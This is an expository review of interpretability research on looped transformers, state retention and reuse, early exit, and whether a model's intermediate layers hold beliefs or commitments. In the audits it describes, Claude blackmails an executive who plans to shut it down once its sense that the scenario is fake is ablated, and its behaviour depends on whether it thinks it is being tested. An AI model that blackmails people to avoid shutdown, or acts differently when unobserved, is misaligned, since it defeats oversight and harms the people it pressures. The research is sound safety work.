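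Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, varied some of these features separately in 730-million-parameter models. Adding the prompt's encoding to every loop of a Huginn-style model (re-injection) raised scores by 6.6 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks and by 4 to 5 points on two coding tests, but lowered them by 3.6 points on competition maths. They suggest that re-injection helps later loops because the state no longer has to carry everything in the prompt. This is plausible, but they measured only benchmark scores. Repeating the single-loop edits on their matched models would show whether re-injection causes a model to rebuild its content.

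### The ordinary transformer

Qwen's average map carried "Italy" over 39 layers, which suggests that an ordinary stack passes some concepts forward in the same way across prompts. The map was otherwise poor. Its top word matched the model's final output only 2% of the time.

This still doesn't prove that one vector survived for 39 layers. The average Jacobian includes the later layers' responses, so if those layers regularly reinforce "Italy", or turn related content into it, the Jacobian will carry "Italy" too.

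An ordinary transformer could also rebuild content, much as Huginn does. Its later layers don't receive the original embeddings again, but they can attend to the states at earlier tokens, which still contain a lot of information about the prompt. Wang and Reid edited Qwen's middle layers all at once, so their results don't show whether later layers would restore what an earlier edit removed. The closest equivalent to editing a single loop of Ouro would be to edit only the first quarter of the middle layers and check whether the original concept returns in the rest.

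## When a computed answer can be kept and reused

A word that stays readable from loop to loop may suggest that the model has finished with that token, whether the model carries the answer forward or keeps rebuilding it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested this inference on small looped transformers by separating three properties. A model computes an answer if the answer is correct at some loop. It retains the answer if the answer is still readable after further loops. The state that holds the answer is reusable if later results are still correct when researchers fix that state and keep running the rest of the model.

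The distinction helps to explain a failure that Bansal and colleagues called overthinking in 2022. Recurrent networks can often solve harder problems by running for more loops than in training, but some then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. (Halawi and colleagues later used the same word for late layers that make an answer worse.) Falling accuracy does not show whether the model never computed the answer, lost it, or held it in a state that later computation could not use. To tell these apart, researchers need to know the right answer at every step, including the steps after an intervention.

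### A state machine in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues therefore used Mealy machines. A Mealy machine is always in one of a few states, and a table gives the next state and an output for each combination of state and input. In this invented example, each entry lists the next state followed by the output.

| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, 1 | C, 0 |
| B | B, 0 | C, 0 |
| C | A, 1 | B, 1 |

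Suppose the machine starts in A and the inputs are 0, 1, 0. The first input takes it to B with output 1, the second takes it to C with output 0, and the third takes it back to A with output 1. The machines in the experiment have four, six or eight states. Each prompt contains the starting state, the whole table and a sequence of inputs (32 in the main tests). At each input's position, the model must predict the new state and the output.

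The model applies one block of two layers repeatedly and, like Huginn, receives the prompt again in every loop. It works through the inputs in order, so that the answer for position $k$ first appears at loop $k$. For the example above, the readouts would look like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After loop 1 | B, 1 | not yet | not yet |
| After loop 2 | ? | C, 0 | not yet |
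| After loop 3 | ? | ? | A, 1 |

The question marks mean that a state may or may not be retained. Once position 2 has used state B, the task doesn't require state B to remain readable at position 1.

### Retention depends on the training target

In the first group of models, training ran as many loops as inputs and scored only the last answer. With 32 inputs, three of these models gave the right last answer 100% of the time at loop 32, but only 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64. Even at loop 32, they had lost so many earlier answers that no example had all 32 positions right.

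This training never rewards a position for keeping its answer. Zhou and colleagues changed only which position was scored, picking one at random in each example instead of always using the last. If position 8 of 32 is picked, its answer must still be readable 24 loops after it first appeared. Three models trained this way got the last answer right 99.8% of the time at loop 64 and 96.6% at loop 96. Scoring all 32 positions gave a lower 94.3% at loop 64, because one of the three models fell to 82.8%. Scoring one answer per example is therefore enough, provided it can come from any position.

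Varying the number of loops in training also helps. Models that always ran four extra loops in training were right 30.0% of the time at loop 64, compared with 85.6% for models that ran a random number of extra loops between zero and eight. Logan found a similar effect in small language models. A model always trained with four loops had a loss of 1.97 at four loops and 2.50 at sixteen, while one trained with a random number of loops stayed at about 1.88.

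Bansal and colleagues' remedy, progressive training, trains models at random depths and blocks gradients from flowing back through the early loops. When Zhou and colleagues adapted it to their task, two of three models never learned to handle 32 inputs. All three models trained with the same random depths but full gradients learned to do so, and they were still right 97.9% of the time at loop 64. This suggests that the benefit comes from the random depths, although the adaptation uses a different architecture and does not test the original method.

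Models that retain answers well can still lose them after more loops. In the models trained on a random position, the share of examples with all 32 answers right fell from 96.0% at loop 64 to 74.1% at loop 96.

### One vector redirects the rest of the run

Models that lose their answers may still have used them in their computation. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of prompts that described the same machine and differed only in the first eight inputs. After loop 8, they replaced the vector at position 8 in one run with the corresponding vector from the other run, then let the model continue.

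In the three-step example, a second prompt with inputs 1, 1, 0 takes the machine from A to C, then to B, then to B again. If the model computes with these vectors, copying the second run's position-1 vector into the first run after loop 1 should change the remaining states from C and A to B and B.

The two continuations differ in 237 of the 256 pairs, so a model unaffected by the replacement would fail on those pairs. In each of ten models trained only on the last answer, all 237 runs matched the new continuation in both state and output at all 24 remaining positions.

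The perfect score depends on reading each position at the loop where its answer appears. If every position is read at loop 32 instead, seven of the ten models show none of the 237 continuations in full, and the other three show one each. The answers fade in the same way in the unedited runs, so the swap did not cause the loss. Reading only the final states would therefore miss a computation that was correct at every step.

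The vector also contains information beyond which state was reached. In models trained on all positions, replacing it with the vector from a run that reached the same state by a different route lowered accuracy at the next position from 100% to 95%.

### Holding a state still

Zhou and colleagues tested reuse by freezing states. They recorded the vector at position $k$ after loop $k$ and wrote it back after every later loop. Positions that had not yet reached their own loop kept updating and could still attend to the frozen vector. As a control, which they call caching, they recorded only the prediction and did not overwrite the state. If caching gives the right answers and freezing does not, the answers were correct when recorded and freezing the states causes the errors.

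Across twelve models, caching kept all 32 answers correct in every example, while freezing left at most 2% of examples fully correct. Freezing failed even in models with good retention, cutting accuracy on the last answer from 100% to 4.1% in those trained on a random position and to 6.3% in those trained with random depths and full gradients.

A single missed update can cause this. In the three-step example, position 1 freezes after loop 1, as soon as B is readable. In loop 2, position 2 reads that vector as it normally would. In loop 3, position 3 reads position 2's vector, which is also normal, and position 1's vector, which has missed one update. In the models trained on the last answer, that missing update lowers accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors then compound along the sequence.

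Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on a very different network, a convolutional maze solver that Bansal and colleagues had trained to avoid overthinking. Without intervention, it solves all 32 small test mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. A maze has no fixed order of positions, so Zhou and colleagues froze each pixel at its settling depth, the last iteration at which its prediction changed in the normal run.

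In both kinds of network, freezing a little later removes most or all of the damage. For the state machines, the table gives accuracy on the last answer.

| Delay before freezing | Trained on a random position | Trained with random depths | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0 of 32 |
| 1 loop | 80.2% | 20.2% | 3 of 32 |
| 2 loops | 99.8% | 87.2% | 28 of 32 |
| 4 loops | 100% | 99.8% | 32 of 32 |

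The 87.2% figure overstates how safe a two-loop delay is, since only about 40% of those examples had every answer right. On larger mazes, the network solved 19 of 32 without intervention, 18 with a four-iteration delay and 2 with a two-iteration delay.

The maze result limits what settling depth can show. Every pixel had already reached its final prediction when it was frozen, yet the network solved no mazes. A readout can stop changing while other parts of the network still depend on changes in the underlying state.

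### Unfinished, or out of step?

The obvious explanation is that a state needs a few more updates before it can be used. Zhou and colleagues point out that the changing states may also provide a timing signal, since their transformers receive no explicit information about position or loop number. Their tests cannot rule this out. Position 3 might find its predecessor by selecting the vector whose answer has just appeared. If position 1 were frozen, it would always look newly computed, so at loop 3 positions 1 and 2 would both be candidates. This would explain why position 3 is the first to fail.

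A further experiment fits the timing account better. In models trained on all positions, the right answer for position 16 is readable at both loop 16 and loop 20. After loop 20, Zhou and colleagues inserted a vector from another run at position 16 and reset position 17 to its own loop-16 state, so that it had to look up its transition again. Position 17 gave the new answer 94.6% of the time with the other run's loop-16 vector, but only 26.3% of the time with its loop-20 vector, about the same as with the reset alone. Both vectors contained the same readable answer, so if states simply improved with further updates, the loop-20 vector, which had received four more, should have worked at least as well.

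The delays in the table are ambiguous for a similar reason. Answers advance by one position per loop, so a two-loop delay also means the next three positions read an up-to-date vector when they first compute their answers. The delays of two to four loops might therefore reflect how many later positions need an up-to-date vector rather than how long a state takes to mature. Repeating the freezing test on models given explicit position and loop numbers would help separate the two explanations.

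### Stopping tokens early

These results matter for early exit, which saves computation by stopping sooner on easy tokens. The Universal Transformer, an early looped design, halts each position separately and copies its state unchanged into every later step, much as in the freezing test. Huginn can stop updating a token when successive loops give nearly the same prediction, and later tokens then attend to its last keys and values. Neither method has to stop at the first correct readout, so Zhou and colleagues' results do not show that they fail. But a correct and stable prediction is not enough reason to stop updating the state. Keeping only the answer is safe, but it saves no computation because the state must keep updating.

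A token that stops after loop 3 of 8 has no keys or values for loops 4 to 8, where later tokens will need them. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) compared three ways of handling this gap in language models with 140 to 770 million parameters. Tokens in these models stopped after about three loops on average. The paper measured prediction error in bits per byte, relative to a model that ran every token for the same number of loops.

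Leaving the gap empty made the models 0.028 to 0.043 bits worse than this baseline. Copying, which computes the missing keys and values from the token's last state, was even worse than leaving the gap empty in the two larger models. Reuse, which keeps the keys and values from the loop where the token stopped, made the models 0.019 to 0.022 bits better than the baseline. In Ouro 1.4B, copying raised the error by 1.56 bits, which makes the model useless, while reuse raised it by 0.08 bits.

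Copying resembles Zhou and colleagues' freezing, but it feeds the stopped state to every layer of the block, an input that none of them received in training. Copying may have failed only because the state was in the wrong format for those layers.

It is harder to explain why reuse works. If the tokens had kept running, their keys would have changed by 13–18% on average and their values by 20–26%, so these states had not finished changing either. In some other models the values would have changed by up to 73%, yet reuse still recovered nearly all of the loss that the gap caused. Wu and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that predicting ordinary text seldom depends on a long chain of exact steps, whereas a single wrong state in a Mealy machine can make everything after it wrong.

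Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that reuse also works in the released Ouro models without retraining. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking averaged 62.3% on six maths, science and coding benchmarks with 2.83 loops per generated token, compared with 62.1% with all four loops. However, almost all of Ouro's tokens stop at loop 2 or 3, usually at the same loop as their neighbours, so there is little mismatch between a token and the states it reads. When Mishra and colleagues trained small models whose tokens stopped at more varied depths, reuse made predictions worse until they included early stopping in the training, so reuse, like retention, depended on what the models had been exposed to in training.

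Two failures show the limits of reuse. The ordinary Ouro-2.6B broke down when the first tokens of the prompt stopped early, and running just the first two tokens at full depth largely fixed it. Sharing only the final loop's keys and values among all loops reduced benchmark performance to zero. As with the loop-20 vector, the more processed state was a worse input.

### When to stop

Many looped models decide when to stop with a halting head, a small extra layer that outputs a stopping probability after each loop. The heads that Wu and colleagues trained in one standard way predicted an average of fewer than four loops out of eight, but the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. The usual rule stops a token once its stopping probabilities add up to 90%. If 18% of the probability falls on loop 8, the first seven loops add up to only 82%, so the token runs all eight even if the predicted average is 3.7.

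Lowering the threshold did not help, because training had scored a weighted mixture of the states from all loops and never a single state. Reading out just one state, even the last, raised the loss by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the difference between their smallest and largest models. Scoring every loop separately, with a strong penalty on late stopping, produced states that the model could use after about three loops. The penalty was necessary because the head's probabilities weighted the losses, so loops with low probability hardly improved. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) also describes how a learned halting distribution both shapes the states during training and selects the exit afterwards.

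Much of the remaining gain disappears in practice. When Wu and colleagues generated 32 sequences together, each step had to wait for the slowest token and took 4.4 to 4.7 loops. The saving from Logan's stopping rule is also counted in loops, not computing time. His test ran every token to the maximum depth and did not examine the missing keys and values.

### What could carry over to ordinary transformers

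Zhou and colleagues' main models have only two layers and a width of 128. Three models with about 32 times as many parameters in the block also failed when frozen, but they were tested on the same synthetic task. The maze check covers a single trained network. Most importantly, all these networks share weights across loops, so every later loop applies the same weights to a frozen state.

In an ordinary transformer, a state held fixed at layer 20 is processed by different weights at layer 21. Tests of CALM, Schuster and colleagues' early-exit method for such models (2022), gave the opposite result to Wu and colleagues' comparison. Copying the hidden state into the skipped layers did little harm, but copying keys and values hurt performance. This makes sense if neighbouring layers share much of the stream's format but each has its own matrices for computing keys and values. The result also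 suggests that an ordinary transformer can sometimes tolerate a frozen state, though early-exit models like CALM are trained to make predictions from their intermediate layers, and standard models are not.

Retention seems likely to depend on training here too. Standard training scores only the last layer's output, so it doesn't directly reward keeping "Texas" readable once later layers have used it to find "Austin". The warning about stable readouts should also apply, because it depends on the difference between a state's own readout and its effect on other positions. The delay of two to four loops doesn't obviously correspond to a particular number of layers.

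The cleanest test would be to train an ordinary transformer, with separate weights for each layer, on the same state machines and freeze each position when its answer appears. In a large language model, researchers could start with the Dallas prompt, where "Texas" is readable at the "Dallas" token of Gemma-3-4B-it from layer 6. They could omit all writes to that position after layer 6, check whether the model still answers "Austin", and then repeat the test from later layers. Adding back each layer's average write would help distinguish an unfinished state from one in the wrong format. If the model still answered "Austin" only when freezing began at layer 15 or later, for example, it needed the changes made at "Dallas" between layers 6 and 15, even though "Texas" was readable throughout.

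## What counts as a model's belief at a given depth

A word may be readable at layer 20, affect later layers and persist to the final layer. Whether it also counts as something the model believes is partly a philosophical question. Suppose a 40-layer model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but answers "Rome" when a researcher removes every layer after the twentieth and feeds layer 20's output straight into the final normalisation and unembedding. Did the full model believe, halfway through, that the tower is in Rome?

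Anyone who says yes is inferring "the model believes P at this layer" from "a lens returns P at this layer". The inference needs at least four premises:

1. The readout reflects the state and not the lens.
2. Later layers use the content.
3. They would use it in many different tasks.
4. The content survives the rest of the computation.

### Testing the premises on Rome

The shortened model does the same arithmetic as the logit lens, so the first premise is in doubt. The researcher could try other landmarks. If the shortened model also answers "Rome" for Big Ben and the Statue of Liberty, then "Rome" is a default answer unrelated to the Eiffel Tower. If it gets the others right, something in this state favours Rome. Even then, another lens might return "Paris" from the same vector.

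To test the second premise, the researcher could replace "Rome" with "Athens" at layer 20 and let the full model continue. If nothing changes, the test gives no evidence that later layers use "Rome". A change would show causal use, but not necessarily belief. Some attention heads lower the score of a word that earlier layers have raised, so later layers might respond to "Rome" only by suppressing it. The result would support a belief only if later layers used Rome as the tower's location, for example to derive "Italy".

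It can be hard to show that a model uses the information a probe recovers at all. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied the carries in multi-digit addition, such as the 1 that moves to the next column in 7 + 5. In two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, linear probes recovered the carries about equally well at every layer. Dalton then replaced activations with those from a matched problem with the opposite carry. In 64 test pairs, this never produced the answer implied by the opposite carry. A method that learns which part of the activation to exchange succeeded in 12.5% of pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier checkpoint. These edits may have missed the right place, so the model might still use its carries. Even so, information that is readable at every layer may not support the second premise.

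The third premise concerns other questions about the same fact. A model that believed the tower was in Rome should also say that it is in Italy, near the Tiber, and that people there speak Italian. The full model presumably answers France, the Seine and French. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude affected some tasks but not others, so how widely a model uses a piece of information across tasks is a matter of degree. People don't apply their beliefs in every situation either, and it would be unreasonable to require that of a model.

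"Rome" fails the fourth premise by stipulation, since "Paris" replaces it as the top answer. However, it isn't obvious that a belief has to last. Someone can believe for a second that the train has left and then see it at the platform. We call this a belief partly because they might have turned round and gone home during that second. Content at layer 20 can affect behaviour only through later layers and, via attention, later tokens, so the effects of a short-lived belief would have to appear there.

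Content that meets all four premises may still not be a belief, because a word alone doesn't make a claim. "Rome" could be present only as another European capital. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that their lens treats a state as a loose collection of concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. A model can also hold content without taking it to be true. When Claude followed an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruit, "orange" was readable over a range of layers, but that doesn't show that Claude believed anything about oranges.

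### Looking for a truth tag

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal representation of truth, which is more specific than a readable word. They describe it as a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false (or with a degree of confidence) and that the model uses to produce its output. In the invented case, the researcher would give the model two complete sentences, one placing the tower in Rome and one in Paris, and check which one layer 20 tags as true.

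They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | Requirement | Question to ask at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Are most true sentences about landmarks tagged as true? |
| Coherence | The tags on related sentences fit together | If "in Rome" is tagged true, is "in Italy" true and "in Paris" false? |
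| Uniformity | Truth has the same representation across subjects | Does the same decoder work on sentences about chemistry? |
| Use | The tags help to determine the output | Does reversing a tag change later answers accordingly? |

Accuracy is measured across many sentences, so one false tag does not disqualify a representation. The tags at layer 20 could be wrong about the Eiffel Tower and still be belief-like, as long as they are right about most landmarks.

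The four conditions don't require a representation to persist into later layers. A representation at layer 20 might meet all four before later layers replace it, and the model would then have a belief-like representation at layer 20 that the tower is in Rome and another at layer 40 that it is in Paris. This contradiction counts against both representations if coherence has to hold across all layers, but not if it only has to hold within a layer. We can therefore use the four conditions to choose what to measure at layer 20, but we still have to decide whether a layer can have beliefs.

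Some researchers object to attributing beliefs to language models at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped. Their reply leaves open the possibility that language models have beliefs, but they accept that the models may turn out to have none.

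Another objection is that Herrmann and Levinstein want their conditions to pick out representations that are useful to researchers as well as belief-like in function. A representation that functioned as a belief but that nobody could interpret would not qualify. This makes sense for a tool meant to detect deception, but less so for the question about Rome, whose answer shouldn't depend on how good our probes are.

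### Belief as a disposition of the whole model

Many accounts of belief do not require an inner tag that marks a state as a belief. Decision theorists in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage infer people's beliefs from their preferences. For example, someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. People also explained each other's actions by their beliefs long before anyone could examine a living brain.

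On this view, layer 20 has no beliefs because only the whole model gives answers, which here are Paris, France and the Seine. Removing half the layers creates a different system with its own dispositions. Similarly, someone who stops halfway through multiplying 12 by 12 on paper will have written down 24, but we wouldn't conclude that they believed the answer was 24.

Herrmann and Levinstein think this approach works badly for language models. A model can't collect the dollar, might not care about it if it could, and showed only a narrow range of behaviour when they wrote in 2024. There is now much more behaviour to interpret. In the audits that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude edits files, runs searches and inserts a fake bug into a codebase. A harder problem is that a model can behave well for different reasons, and its behaviour in a single setting may not show which reason applies.

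### Belief as content available in the middle layers

One of those audits provides the best case for looking inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. The Jacobian lens returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the middle layers, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The same content affected both what the model wrote about its situation and what it did, as we would expect of a belief that the scenario was staged.

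This fits the view that beliefs are contents a model can report and reason with, and it gives those contents an approximate location. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model did not name lightning until it described the thought, so the vector did more than make the word more likely throughout the reply.

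If the shortened model's "Rome" came from such content, and swapping it for "Athens" changed answers about the country and the language, then on this view there would be good reason to count "Rome" as the model's belief at layer 20. Layer 20 of 40 is also well inside the band of layers where Gurnee and colleagues find such content in Claude. But content can be available to a model without the model accepting it as true. The model that reported lightning as a thought it had detected made no claim about the weather.

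### Belief as what reaches the output

A third view is that intermediate content is working material and only the final output counts as the model's belief. Ordinary training scores the last layer's output, and the final distribution ranks candidates such as Rome, Paris and Athens, which a middle layer can contain at once without ranking.

The relevant evidence for a model's preference is its ranking of possible words before one is chosen at random. A model that gives Paris 95% and Rome 3% will sometimes output "Rome" when it picks words at random according to their probabilities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls the mistake of treating such an output as the model's preference "selection misattribution".

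Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe an experiment that poses a more serious difficulty in their commentary on the Claude results. The researchers showed Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the later workspace layers made "France" a less likely answer to both requests. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, Claude failed to avoid France about five times as often. The model seems to need "France" in those earlier layers to keep it out of its answer. When Claude follows the instruction and names Italy, its output doesn't show that it recognised France, even though its success depends on having done so.

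### No fact at each layer

The three views so far assume that the question about layer 20 has an answer. In *Time and the Observer*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) give a reason to doubt this, although they are writing about conscious experience in humans. They reject the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where everything comes together and where the time something arrives determines when it is experienced.

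One of Dennett and Kinsbourne's examples is an illusion in which two spots of different colours flash one after the other, a short distance apart. People see a single moving spot that changes colour partway along its path. The brain can't produce the colour change until it has registered the second flash, yet people experience the change as happening before that flash. Perhaps they first experience a stationary spot and the brain then rewrites the memory, or perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has finished editing. These explanations differ only if there is a definite point at which content becomes conscious, which Dennett and Kinsbourne deny.

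In their alternative, the Multiple Drafts model, many processes revise content in parallel. This produces multiple drafts, and "no one is more correct than another". Asking a person at different times produces different accounts. Asking too early can reveal how soon the brain makes some distinction, but it disrupts the normal process.

Removing the last 20 layers is a very early probe of this kind. On the Multiple Drafts view, "Rome" at layer 20 and "Paris" at layer 40 are two drafts. Each word still becomes readable, and starts to affect other layers, at exact layers. Dennett and Kinsbourne likewise accept that brain events that fix some content have precise times and places. But on this view there would be no further fact about when the model came to believe "Paris".

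A transformer's last layer is a finish line only for the next token. Every prediction has to pass through it, but later tokens can also attend to middle-layer states directly, so "Rome" at layer 20 could influence the rest of a paragraph even though the next word is "Paris". Dennett and Kinsbourne ask which result should count if A beats B to one finish line and B beats A to another, and the same question arises here.

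Someone who thinks of belief as a disposition can accept all of this. On that view, the whole model believes that the tower is in Paris, and there is no separate fact about what each layer believes. The two views conflict mainly with the idea that content becomes a belief when it enters a particular layer.

### Two countries in one word

That idea would gain support if the model's processing changed abruptly at some depth. The global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, predicts such a change in the brain. When a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, activity suddenly amplifies itself after about 250 milliseconds and spreads across many regions, which they call ignition. A stimulus exactly at the threshold sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes fades, with few intermediate responses.

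Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar using ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of the country that follows with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{Spain}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{France}}.$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in each combination. At every layer, they measured where the state at that token lay on the line from the pure Spain state to the pure France state. One way to write this share is

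$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for pure Spain and 1 for pure France.

In early layers, the share is roughly proportional to the mixture, so an input that is 60% France gives a share of around 0.6. From about 38% of the model's depth, the share is close to either 0 or 1 and switches between them at a threshold. The 60% mixture would therefore become France in a sentence where the threshold is 0.5, but Spain in one where it is 0.7. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, middle and late layers tend to favour one country in any given sentence.

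The Jacobian lens, which this measurement does not use, gives matching results. A few layers into the model, the lens finds the country for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By 38% of the model's depth, it finds a country for both.

But a sharp threshold in the mixture can develop gradually across layers. Suppose the share is roughly $\sigma(k_\ell(\alpha-\alpha^*))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\alpha^*$ is the threshold, and the steepness $k_\ell$ grows by 30% per layer. For a mixture 0.1 above the threshold, the share is 0.60 when $k_\ell$ is 4 and 0.996 ten layers later. The state has gone from mixed to nearly pure France, although each layer increased the steepness by the same factor. To distinguish this from ignition, we would need to know whether the steepness grows steadily or jumps between layers. The layers that Gurnee and colleagues sampled may be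 too far apart to show the difference.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in Claude. They later added a note that the ambiguous inputs do lead to a quick, all-or-none choice. The decisive test they propose is to show a model images at increasing contrast and check whether workspace content switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond in proportion. This would test whether any content gets in at all, whereas a mixture of France and Spain tests which of two contents gets in, because it always contains plenty of evidence for some country.

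They also point out that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once per token. They suggest that depth might play the role of time, because successive layers carry out successive steps. The analogy is incomplete because ignition also strengthens activity in the regions that first processed the stimulus, and a later layer of an ordinary transformer can't send anything back to an earlier layer at the same token.

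Whatever the mechanism, the model is determining which word it has received. This is more like hearing a mumbled word as "France" than forming an opinion about France. It could count as a commitment to one reading of the input, depending on how we define commitment.

### A strict definition of commitment

A model is committed to an answer at some layer, in the strict sense, if three things are true:

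- A simple decoder recovers the answer from the state, and the decoder isn't supplying it.
- Replacing the answer in the state changes later results to match the replacement.
- Without any intervention, the answer keeps a clear lead through all the remaining layers.

The last condition can be checked only after the remaining layers have run. It requires a clear lead because a tiny one might last by chance. It is also weaker than reusability, since small looped models can fail when researchers freeze a state whose readout has already stopped changing.

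"Rome" at layer 20 meets at most the first two conditions. "Paris" trivially meets the third at layer 40 because no layers remain, so it is more useful to find how much earlier it meets all three. The ambiguous countries meet the first condition well and probably meet the third, since the threshold stays about equally sharp in later layers. The projection does not test the second, although swaps in other prompts show that later layers often use country names present at these depths.

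Commitment in this sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for belief. A model could be committed from layer 15 onward to a word that a user told it to write. It could also answer "Paris" in every conversation, as a believer would, but settle on the word only in its last few layers.

### Commitment across tokens

Several studies from 2026 use the word "commitment" for a different process. When a model writes out its reasoning, it runs through all its layers once for each token. These studies measure at which token the answer becomes stable, not at which layer.

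In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define commitment for yes-or-no questions. After each token $t$, they calculate the log-probability of the model continuing with a "yes" verdict minus that of a "no" verdict, and call the difference $\delta_t$. The model commits at the first token from which $\delta_t$ always favours the eventual answer, provided that $|\delta_t|$ is at least 2 at that token. A difference of 2 means the favoured answer has 88% of the two answers' combined probability.

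Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to write a five-line response ending with a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. The verdict appeared at about token 43 on average, and the model had committed to it about 17 tokens earlier. When the task was to compare two sums, the gap was 31 tokens. In eight runs, the model committed early to a wrong answer, so the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues state that they are not measuring belief in general.

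Each $\delta_t$ comes from the model's final output, after every layer has run, so it can't reveal what happens between layers. An invented example with a 36-layer model shows why. The entries are the answers favoured at each point.

| | Token 10 | Token 26 | Token 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | no | no | no |
| Layer 24 | no | no | yes |
| Layer 36 | no | yes | yes |

The model commits to "yes" at token 26 under the token-level definition, because the bottom row doesn't change after that. But "no" is ahead throughout the top row, so the answer still changes within every later pass through the layers. A lens study of token 26 would show a late revision in the middle column.

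The study also does not meet the causal condition. When Zhang and colleagues pushed the model's internal states towards the other answer, $\delta_t$ moved slightly but rarely changed which answer it favoured, and the verdict did not reliably change.

Early decodability is even weaker evidence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who decoded final answers early in the reasoning on easy multiple-choice questions. Han and colleagues point out that reasoning often names several candidates, and that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe might detect this upcoming word instead of a decision.

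One experiment applied two probes to Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles it solved correctly, at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. The probe for the candidate about to appear was right 97% of the time (23% by chance), and the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time (19% by chance). The final-answer probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but it was right 86% of the time one token before.

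The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, with a different probe and with reasoning mode on. The model's final answer was much easier to decode than the next option it would mention, and the probe decoded it well even before the model had named any option. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe usually gave that wrong answer and rarely the correct one. They changed the model, the task, the probe and the positions together, so it's unclear which change caused the reversal.

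They also ran an exploratory intervention on the puzzles. At layer 20, just before the model named one candidate, they inserted the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the inserted state came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as rarely as without intervention. So a state can largely determine the next name the model writes while having almost no effect on its final answer.

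Asking the model afterwards doesn't show when it decided either. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is asked to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10, replies only "DONE", and reveals the number some turns later. Suppose the model always chooses the most likely token until the final reply, where it picks at random. Repeated games can then end in different numbers, even though the model's state was identical in all of them until that reply. The number revealed in a particular game therefore can't have been stored in advance. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating the later report as evidence of an earlier choice.

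The same caution applies to a test in which Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the Jacobian lens returned "Soccer", and swapping it for "Rugby" changed the reply to "Rugby". The swap would work whether Claude had represented soccer since reading the request or selected it only at the colon. Reading the states at earlier tokens, and swapping the sport only there, would help distinguish these possibilities.
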